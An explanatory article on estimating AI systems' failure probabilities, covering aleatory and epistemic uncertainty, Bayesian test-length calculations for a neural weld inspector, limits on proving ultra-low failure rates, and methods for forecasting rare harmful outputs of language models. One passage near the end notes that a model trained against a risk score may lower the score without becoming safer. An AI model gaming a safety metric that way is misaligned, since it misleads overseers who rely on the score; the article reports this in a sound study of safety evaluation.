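# Uncertainty about the performance of AI systems: probabilistic frameworks, metrics, benchmarks and the comparison with human operators

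## What is uncertain about a learned system's performance

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models. All of them make errors, and usually nobody knows exactly how often. A developer can count the errors on a test set, but a test set is only a sample, and the system will receive other inputs in use. If errors are rare, the count may be zero even though the true rate is not. Engineers and statisticians express this uncertainty as probabilities, and they try to reduce it with metrics (agreed ways to score performance) and benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks). Where a person did the job before, they can also use older methods for estimating how often people fail.

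A neural network, a learned system built from layers of simple numerical units, can check welds for flaws, a job that qualified human inspectors otherwise do. It sorts radiographs, which are images made by passing X-rays or gamma rays through the metal, into "clear" and "flawed". A nuclear plant might accept the system only if it misses at most one flawed weld in 1,000. An assessor who has to say how sure she is that the system meets this requirement might answer "95% sure that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000". Her answer contains two probabilities, a limit on how often the system misses flawed welds (1 in 1,000) and her confidence that the system stays within that limit (95%).

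The weld figures that follow are illustrative unless a named source supplies them, and the real standard is looser. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on a joint project with other regulators and nuclear companies, includes a system of this kind. Its target is a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, at a 95% confidence level, so one miss in ten is acceptable. ONR calls this the current industry standard. Like the assessor's answer, the target has two parts, although a statistician's confidence level is not quite the same as a person being 95% sure.

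### Why a fixed network has a failure probability

The failure probability of a system is the chance that it fails on one demand drawn at random from its real use. In the example a demand is one flawed weld and a failure is a miss. (False alarms on sound welds are failures too, but they have their own probability.) "Drawn at random from its real use" only means something once somebody has described the use, so the definition leans on an operating profile: how often each kind of input or situation occurs in practice. If flaws of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all flawed welds, and the system misses a fraction $m_k$ of them, the failure probability is

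$$p = \sum_k w_k m_k.$$

Suppose 80% of flawed welds have pores and 20% have lack of fusion, where the metal has not bonded. The system misses 1 in 5,000 of the welds with pores and 1 in 250 of those with lack of fusion. Then $p = 0.8 \times 0.0002 + 0.2 \times 0.004 = 0.00096$, and the system just passes. At a site where lack of fusion makes up 40% of the flaws, $p$ rises to 0.00172 and the system fails, although the network has not changed. A failure probability depends on both the system and the profile, so a supplier's figure is incomplete without the profile.

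Once training is over, the network is a fixed function that gives the same answer for the same radiograph every time. It either catches a particular flawed weld or misses it. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a flawed weld, the element of chance is which weld arrives next. In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard says that all computer systems are strictly deterministic, but that learned systems take such large and complex inputs that it is more helpful to ask how they respond to groups of inputs, such as images of traffic lights. Over a group, it says, the behaviour looks probabilistic.

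With conventional software, engineers generally try to find the inputs that cause failures instead of averaging over them. They test at the boundaries between cases because they can predict what happens in between. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a later study for the same regulator, explains why this approach does not work for learned models. A learned model's output is often a badly behaved function of its input, with defects far from any boundary that a tester would think to probe, so success on two similar radiographs is weak evidence about a third that lies between them. Adelard concludes that failures are systematic in principle, but that it is more practical to treat them as random because nobody can characterise the inputs that cause them.

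### One output and the whole system

A network like this usually attaches a score to each answer, for instance 0.98 for "clear". That score applies to one weld, so it isn't the quantity the assessor wants, $p$, which is a property of the system over all the flawed welds it will inspect.

Uncertainty about the failure rate $p$ can be low when uncertainty about a single output is high, and vice versa. After a very large test, an assessor might know that a system misses almost exactly 1 flawed weld in 1,000, yet its answer on one unclear radiograph could still be as likely to be wrong as right. Or a newly trained network might give every image a score of 0.99 while the assessor knows almost nothing about $p$. If answers with a score of 0.98 were right 98% of the time, the scores would at least be a start towards estimating the failure rate. Adelard finds little evidence of how such scores correspond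 to the probability of being right, and advises operators not to rely on them. ONR's sandbox report, published a month later, lists "visible levels of uncertainty" among the things that support an operator's trust. The two positions are compatible only if someone has first checked that the displayed levels reflect how likely the system is to be right. Researchers have many ways of scoring uncertainty about a single output, some of them based on entropy, but none of these scores is a failure probability.

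The assessor's knowledge of $p$ is represented by a probability distribution, which assigns some of her belief to values below 1 in 1,000, some to values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on. The distribution is called her prior before she takes a piece of evidence into account, and her posterior afterwards. She is "95% sure" that $p$ is no more than 1 in 1,000 if 95% of her posterior lies at or below that value.

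### Chance and lack of knowledge

Her answer combines two kinds of uncertainty, which writers on risk call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty (often written "aleatoric" in machine learning) comes from chance, and it remains even for someone who knows all the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A fair test of the distinction is whether it ever changes a number that somebody needs.

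Suppose an assessor is certain that system A fails on 1% of demands. She thinks system B is equally likely to never fail or to fail on 2% of demands.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The next demand fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The next two demands both fail | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 demands pass without a failure | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Failures in 1,000 demands, average | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in 1,000 demands, standard deviation | 3.1 | 10.5 |

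The probability of failure on the next demand is the same for both, since half of 2% is 1%. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes the same point about a coin that may or may not be fair: for someone who cares only about a single toss, the two uncertainties merge into one, and the distinction between them may not matter.

Two failures in a row are another matter. For A the probability is $0.01 \times 0.01$. For B it is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02 \times 0.02$, twice as much, because a first failure rules out the perfect version and leaves a system that fails 2% of the time. For three in a row the ratio is four to one. In general the chance of two failures is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of the assessor's belief about it:

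$$P(\text{two failures}) = E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

For A the variance is zero. For B it is 0.0001, which accounts for the whole difference.

A gets through 100 demands without failing with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and B with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.57$. If B does so, the assessor's probability that it is perfect rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, and her probability that it will fail on the next demand drops from 1% to about 0.23%. She learns nothing about A from the same record, and her probability that it will fail on the next demand stays at 1% however long the run of successes.

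The last row of the table matters most to a plant with many welds. Over $n$ demands, the variance in the number of failures splits into a part from chance and a part from ignorance:

$$n\,E[p(1-p)] + n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

With one demand, ignorance accounts for about 1% of B's total variance, which equals A's. With 1,000 demands it accounts for over 90%, because its contribution grows with the square of $n$. System A will then produce about 10 misses, while System B will produce either none or about 20, so the assessor should not expect to see B's average of 10.

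Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an influential paper in structural engineering, stress that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that an analyst who has mislabelled the uncertainty may not notice. An engineer who treated B's failures as independent would underestimate the probability of two failures by a factor of two, and of three failures by a factor of four. Safety cases that rely on several things not going wrong together are exposed to this error. Adelard similarly warns that sharing a task among many identical learned systems brings limited benefit if one systematic fault makes all of them fail.

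### Is the distinction in the world or in the model?

So the split changes numbers. People still disagree about whether it describes anything outside the analyst's head.

One tradition treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the world. SSHAC, a US committee on earthquake hazard, defined it as inherent in a random phenomenon and held that further study cannot reduce it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. They hold that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, and they treat the wind load on a building as random. But they add that engineers know the wind's statistics only from past records, so every model of the randomness is itself incomplete knowledge that improves with more data.

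In *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a panel that reviewed SSHAC's work thought the classification ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, a position it traces to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, among others. The panel argues that an analyst can model earthquakes near a site as random events scattered over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number, position and stress nobody knows. The ground beneath the site is the same in both cases, and the average hazard is about the same, but the fault model gives far more "epistemic" uncertainty.

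Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen take a pragmatic position between the two. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the model and the person using it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) apply this view to their own field in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, quoting the two engineers' remark that the terms are clear only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, illustrate it in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* with a universe of two planets. Newton's laws give a deterministic model of the planets' motion, and a long record of observed positions gives a probabilistic one. Both models are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Gansch and Adee reserve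 inherent randomness for systems that reach theoretical limits of determinism, such as quantum mechanics.

System A's 1% miss rate in weld inspection looks like pure chance if the analyst describes a demand only as "a flawed weld". If she also records the metal's thickness, she may find that A misses 0.25% of flaws in thin plate and 4% in thick plate, which averages 1% when thin plate accounts for 80% of the flaws. Part of what she called chance was then the effect of thickness. However, she now has two rates to estimate and fewer examples for each. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that adding dimensions to the data lowers aleatory uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty.

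Machine learning researchers are again debating the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, mostly because many had come to use "epistemic" to mean simply "reducible". The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows how this definition fails when a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve. One school calls the resulting error aleatory because more data will never remove it, while another does not because a better model would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to using two words for four things: a model's uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, how well the model performs and how scattered the data are.

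*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which more training data from the same source, however much is collected, carry no information about an unknown quantity, but a single observation from elsewhere reveals it exactly. Similarly, if a weld archive covers only thin plate, another million radiographs from it would leave the miss rate on thick plate as unknown as before, while a modest batch of thick-plate radiographs from a different workshop would begin to reveal it. The paper therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples can remove and a part that only a change in the source of the data can remove. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes more generally that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as data, computation or model capacity. It also cautions that shrinking uncertainty is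 not always good news, because a model can become more confident while moving further from reality.

The model-relative view is more convincing for a learned inspector. The network is deterministic, the flaws are already in the metal, and "chance" stands for everything about the next weld that the analyst has chosen not to describe. The distinction between kinds of uncertainty is still useful. Someone who agrees with de Finetti that there is only one kind will still put the probability of two failures in a row at 0.0002 for B and 0.0001 for A, because those figures follow from her beliefs, however she labels their parts. She should tell readers which description of a demand she used and what evidence would change her mind.

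The earthquake panel uses a coin flip to show that the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty need not affect a decision. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, but no sensible person would change her bet. The average is enough if the estimate will stay the same for the life of a project. If new information may change the estimate, the decision should also account for the possible changes, because a hazard estimate that rises above the legal limit after construction can force an expensive refit, while one that falls saves little. A plant that accepts system B faces the same problem, since experience will move the estimate towards zero or up to 2%, and at 2% somebody may have to re-inspect every weld the system has cleared.

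### Parameters, models and omissions

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to model the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guidance on uncertainty in these assessments as NUREG-1855, now in a revised edition by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. An earlier NRC draft divides epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

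Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model. For the weld system these are the miss rates for pores and for lack of fusion, which the assessor estimates from a limited set of examples. Model uncertainty concerns the model's structure. She may have assumed that the mix of flaws stays constant, or that misses on neighbouring welds are independent, when a batch of badly exposed films would produce a cluster of misses. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out. The draft mentions phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that people have recognised but have no agreed method for handling. A new welding process with an unfamiliar type of flaw would be an unrecognised phenomenon, and a slow drift in how operators respond to the system's alarms might be a recognised factor with no agreed method.

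Gansch and Adee treat omissions from a model as a separate category, which they call ontological uncertainty. In their two-planet universe, better measurement of the planets' shapes reduces epistemic uncertainty, whereas the arrival of a third planet shows that both models were wrong from the start. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, and they offer surprise as a rough test. They keep the category because the two kinds call for different responses in practice. More observations of the expected kind steadily improve a parameter estimate, but correcting an omission requires watching the system in the field and being ready to rebuild the model. In an open environment, the risk of omission never disappears.

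Systems A and B involve only parameter uncertainty. The assessor allowed only two possible failure rates for B, so a record without failures could only make her more confident that B was perfect. If she had considered a third possibility, such as B doing well on every flaw in the test archive but badly on one missing from it, 100 successes would have done nothing to rule it out. Such calculations are only as good as the list of possibilities they start with, and that list is hard to write for a learned system.

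### What the nuclear regulator was told in 2021 and in 2026

Adelard's 2021 study examined how far existing UK nuclear regulation could cover learned systems. People often describe the UK approach as deterministic, with probabilistic calculations to confirm the design. Adelard pointed out that a deterministic argument also rests on analyses and judgements, so its conclusion is uncertain. Probability can be used to explore that uncertainty, "providing it can cope with epistemic issues". Learned systems would be uncertain in their performance "just as people are", and regulators would need metrics of uncertainty and benchmarks to evaluate them.

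The proviso matters because a framework that kept only the average failure probability would rate A and B the same, and so could not cope with epistemic issues. The study left open what statistical testing of a learned system would involve, and how anyone could carry out the "complete" independent checking that UK guidance expects of safety software when there are so many possible inputs. It also noted that a reliable system is not necessarily safe, because in a complicated environment a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident.

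By 2026 there were many more metrics and benchmarks, but the frequency of failure was still missing. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which updates the plan from five years earlier, grades the risk of a deployment by how badly a failure would affect safety functions and whether monitors or people would notice it. A missed weld flaw is hard to notice because "clear" is a plausible answer and nothing looks wrong until some other part of the plant is affected. The grading leaves out how often failures happen, which Adelard says "may be hard to determine". For example, when inputs are unlike anything in the training data, the likelihood of failure is very difficult to estimate and may change whenever developers retrain the system.

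A table meant for sorting applications into broad grades can reasonably leave out frequency, but such a table doesn't help the assessor, whose requirement is stated as a frequency. According to Adelard's companion study, nobody can at present show that learned components are as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. The argument for using one must therefore show that the surrounding system can tolerate its failures, or catch them and recover. Adelard still wants some evidence about the component itself, because a system that is nearly always wrong is useless even if it fails safely.

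That evidence is incomplete for the weld project in ONR's sandbox report. In the planned workflow, one learned component sorts radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", a second decides which defects need action, and a human radiographer reviews only a sample of the decisions. The developers train and test their models on images of each defect type, with no normal welds in either set. Such tests can help estimate how often the system misses defects, but not how often it flags sound welds. The two rates trade off against each other. Missed defects are a safety risk, and false alarms mean rework. Images of defects are also scarce because the industry produces few defective welds. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic images. These would provide more examples, but the defects in them might not resemble those at the plant.

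Even a large archive may contain few relevant cases. If 1 weld in 100 has a flaw that matters, an archive of 100,000 radiographs contains about 1,000 welds with such flaws. A system that misses exactly 1 in 1,000, the assessor's limit, would have about a 37% chance of detecting all of them. A system with twice that miss rate would have about a 14% chance.

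## Estimating a failure probability from tests

A perfect score on the archive's 1,000 flawed welds would be weak evidence that the system meets the limit. A system that just meets it is less than three times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails twice as often. To be 95% sure that the system meets the limit, the assessor needs a longer test. She can calculate the length needed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

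### From a count of misses to a probability

Suppose the system inspects $n$ flawed welds and misses $k$ of them. If each weld is a separate trial with failure probability $p$, the result follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The assessor also needs a prior for $p$. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ set its shape, and $a = b = 1$ makes it uniform, so that no value between 0 and 1 is favoured beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the evidence:

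$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1} \times p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}.$$

The binomial coefficient does not involve $p$, so it drops out when she rescales the total to 1. The posterior is another beta distribution, with the number of misses, $k$, added to $a$ and the number of detections, $n-k$, added to $b$. The posterior mean, $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$, is her probability that the system will miss the next flawed weld.

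With a uniform prior and no misses, the posterior density is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The area under it from 0 up to a limit $x$ is her probability that the system meets that limit:

$$P(p \le x) = 1 - (1-x)^{n+1}.$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a probability of 95%, she needs $0.999^{n+1} \le 0.05$, which gives $n = 2{,}994$. About 3,000 flawed welds without a miss therefore support the claim "below 1 in 1,000 with 95% probability". Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests.

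One miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 flawed welds, and two raise it to about 6,300. At a plant where 1 weld in 100 has a flaw that matters, even the test with no misses needs all the flawed welds from 300,000 welds. The real industry target in ONR's sandbox report, 90% detection at 95% confidence, is much easier to test, since 29 detections out of 29 are enough.

### Credible and confident

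That target uses the classical notion of confidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock give the formula for a test without failures as $C = 1 - R^n$, where $R$ is the probability of success in one trial, $n$ is the number of trials and $C$ is the confidence. With $R = 0.999$ and $C = 0.95$, the test needs 2,995 welds, one more than in the Bayesian calculation.

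The Bayesian statement is about this system and means that, given the prior and the test record, $p$ has a 95% probability of being below the limit. The classical statement is about the test. It means that a run this long without failures would happen at most 5% of the time if $p$ were at or above the limit. Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote that statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability because, once the data are in, the calculated interval either contains the true rate or does not.

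Suppose a supplier makes equal numbers of two kinds of system, with miss rates of 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000. About 6.7% of the better kind and 3.7% of the worse kind would pass a test of 2,995 flawed welds without a miss. The classical statement holds, since fewer than 5% of the systems that exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 pass. But about 35% of the systems that pass exceed the limit. An assessor who knew the supplier's record would include it in her prior and would not say she was 95% sure that a system that passed met the limit.

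The classical confidence level also depends on when the supplier plans to stop testing. If the supplier intends to stop at 2,995 welds with no misses but continue to 4,742 after a single miss, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, so the test no longer gives 95% confidence. The posterior depends only on the misses and detections, so the Bayesian assessor can allow the extension, though she should still ask whether the supplier has shown her every test.

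Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a single probability for the event of interest. They find the classical interpretation contrived because it depends on hypothetical experiments. They acknowledge that the Bayesian approach requires someone to choose a prior.

### How much the prior matters

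The uniform prior puts 99.9% of the assessor's initial belief on miss rates above her limit, even though it looks neutral. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, with $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with $p$ or a rescaled version, such as the odds.

| Flawed welds, no misses | Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Probability that $p \le 0.001$ |
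|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Uniform | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 26% |
| 300 | Jeffreys | 0.0017 | 0.0064 | 56% |
| 3,000 | Uniform | 0.00033 | 0.0010 | 95% |
| 3,000 | Jeffreys | 0.00017 | 0.00064 | 99% |

After 300 welds, the system probably meets the requirement under one prior and probably fails it under the other, although both priors are considered neutral. With the Jeffreys prior, about 1,920 welds without a failure would be enough for the 95% claim.

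Without any misses, the two means differ by a factor of about two, however many tests the system passes. Only misses bring them closer, and after ten the means differ by about 5% (10.5 versus 11). Someone assessing a very reliable system will see few or no misses, so she can't expect the data to make her prior irrelevant.

Littlewood and Strigini show that, in their version of the problem, representing total ignorance by letting $a$ and $b$ shrink towards zero does not work when there are no failures, because the posterior is not a proper probability distribution and is useless for prediction. Some convention for choosing the prior is therefore necessary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, estimates the rate of a misbehaviour seen $K$ times in $N$ conversations as $(K+\tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$, the posterior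 mean under the Jeffreys prior, so that a count of zero does not become a rate of zero. This convention works well for comparing forecasts, but a safety claim needs either a defensible prior or the worst prior consistent with what the assessor believes.

### What the calculation assumes

The binomial formula assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand radiographs of 300 welds, ten per weld, may provide little more information than 300 independent tests. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample from real use. If the test archive contains only flaws that are easy to detect, the estimate will understate the failure probability in real use, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

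The estimate also depends on judging correctly what counts as a miss. If the reference inspectors wrongly record a miss once in 1,000 welds, a perfect system has only a 5% chance of inspecting 3,000 welds with no recorded misses. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. A flaw that the reference inspectors overlooked never enters the archive of flawed welds, and the network may well overlook it too.

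Language models pose the further problem of defining failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) takes 9,000 responses from each of several models to the same 90 prompts and counts the failures under narrower and broader definitions, some of which count gibberish as a failure. The ratios between the models' failure rates change with the definition. Since the expected number of incidents is the failure probability times the number of uses, people who disagree about the definition will also disagree about how many incidents to expect.

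Finally, the system has to stay the same. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR distinguishes pre-trained systems from continuously learning ones, whose behaviour can change in use and may become unsafe. A continuously learning system has no single $p$ to estimate. Retraining or a software update also invalidates the estimate, because the new network is a different function and may miss flaws that the old one caught. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about conventional software, where there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix.

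The assessor can still use the old record, but she has to say how she thinks the update might have gone wrong. Suppose the old version detected 3,000 flaws out of 3,000, and she is 90% sure that the update left the miss rate unchanged. Her probability that the system meets the limit drops from 95% to about 86%. She then tests the new version on 300 flawed welds and sees no misses. If she thinks a bad update could leave the miss rate anywhere between 0 and 1, the 300 tests almost rule out a bad update, and her probability rises to 96%. If she instead thinks a bad update would raise the miss rate to 2 in 1,000, her probability rises only to 90%, and she needs about 800 tests in total without a miss to get back to 95%.

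Williams and colleagues have data on how well evidence from one version of a language model applies to the next. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they forecast its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by replaying earlier users' conversations through it. They compared these forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. But among the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in 8. The old rates were a good guide mainly where little had changed, and nobody could have identified those categories without new evidence.

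### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Three thousand flawed welds are hard to collect, but the task is possible. Some requirements are far stricter. The one that Littlewood and Strigini discuss most is for civil aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in $10^9$ hours of operation. They assume a constant failure rate per hour and a flat prior on that rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

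$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

so there is an even chance of a further failure-free period as long as the one already observed. (Welds obey the same rule: after 3,000 clean inspections, the chance that the next 3,001 are also clean is exactly one half.) A median time to failure of $10^9$ hours would therefore take $10^9$ hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years.

A stronger prior shortens the test, but an example from Littlewood and Strigini shows how strong that prior may have to be. The requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. For the test to raise an observer's estimate of the system's chance of surviving a million hours to 50%, that estimate must already have been 45.8%, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points.

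Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion at NASA by classical methods. For a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examine two apparent shortcuts, one of which is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the last fault before the target would take an estimated 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

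The other is to have three separately written versions of the program vote. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more fail together about 3 times in $10^{12}$ executions. Without independence, the failure probability for an hour of operation could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100. To establish independence by experiment, engineers would have to measure how often pairs of versions fail together, a rate as low as the one they were trying to avoid measuring.

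Kalra and Paddock apply the failure-free formula to automated cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

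### Testing the premises

The arithmetic in these papers is sound, but their conclusions depend on what counts as a test and what else one is prepared to believe. Simulation affects what counts as a test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on their paper and note that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive testing feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated environment and the automatic detection of failures can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that later writers attributed to them, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The weld network can process 3,000 radiographs quickly, so computing time hardly matters, and the supply of real flaws limits the test.

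One can also count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, points out that seat belts and air bags will still prevent deaths in crashes when a computer drives. He reads off the RAND graph that a million miles, or 10,000 miles by each of 100 cars, would be enough if the test counts crashes. The suggestion is good, but it assumes that automated cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes and that the cars drive the million miles without a crash. Google's cars had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, though most were too minor to need reporting.

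The argument about strong priors relies on a smooth family of priors, so it does not hold for every prior. Suppose an observer gives a program a 10% chance of being perfect and a 90% chance of failing about once in 100 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should be over 99.9% sure that it is perfect. The test can raise her confidence this much because, as with system B, she had ruled out every failure rate in between, such as one failure in 100,000 hours. An all-or-nothing prior of this kind may be reasonable for a short program whose mathematical proof of correctness might contain an error, but not for a neural network, which nearly always has some residual error rate.

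Littlewood and Strigini also consider evidence other than testing, and find each kind limited. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project an $11/12$ probability of success, which is far short of what an aircraft needs. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description that may not match the world. Combining such evidence with a long failure-free test helps, but in their judgement not dramatically. This part of their case rests on experience with software up to 1993 and could be weakened by better evidence about development methods, though in 2011 they complained that hardly anyone had collected any.

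The remaining option is to design the plant so that its safety doesn't depend on software with such a low failure rate. According to a 1993 paper, UK nuclear guidelines did not allow a claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection had to provide any further reliability. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed UK reactor needed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per demand, which would take about 3 billion failure-free tests to support.

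### Extrapolating to rare failures

All these calculations record each test only as a pass or a failure, so a system that nearly failed 50 times has the same clean record as one that never came close. Tests of language models can reveal more, because these models generate text by drawing each successive piece at random from probabilities that they compute. A prompt that produced a harmless response may therefore have had a measurable chance of producing a harmful one. Even rare failures matter when a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times a day.

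Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly from Anthropic, use near misses to forecast the worst case. For each test query they measure the probability $q$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the fraction $S$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

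$$\log S(\psi) = \alpha\psi + \beta.$$

The method fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest scores and extends the fitted line to the score that, for example, one query in 100,000 would exceed.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to fit the method and up to 90,000 to check its forecasts. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings for this task, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, assumed that test and real queries come from the same source, and gave no error bars for individual forecasts.

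Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. They trace such errors to random noise, to curvature in what should be a straight line, and to rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the small sample but present in the large one. These rare prompts may explain much of the contrast with Jones and colleagues, who generated all the queries for a given substance from a single instruction, so their large samples probably contained few kinds of query that were missing from the small ones. Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until the forecast works, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model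 trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Another approach is to measure a rare failure in an altered version of the model that fails often, then use the result to calculate the original model's failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply this to failures that safety training has made rare. In their main example, 2,000 runs of a model before and after such training typically produced no failures in either version, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. Of 41 estimates made with the method, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and it can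 go wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without altering the model. They repeatedly copy the half-finished responses that look most likely to end in failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights of the responses so that the estimate is right on average. But their method covers only one fixed prompt, not a whole operating profile.

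Researchers have tested most of these methods at rates they can still measure directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) goes down to $10^{-9}$ by using very small models, for which some 4 billion random inputs had established the true rates. Some estimators often returned zero for the rarest events, and another consistently overestimated. Which one ranked best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. A nuclear assessor would penalize them heavily and prefer the estimator that overestimates.

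The OpenAI replay study is the closest to an ordinary test, since it counts failures on about 1.3 million real conversations. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one, and less from changes in what users asked. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's warning about the apparatus. Williams and colleagues add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

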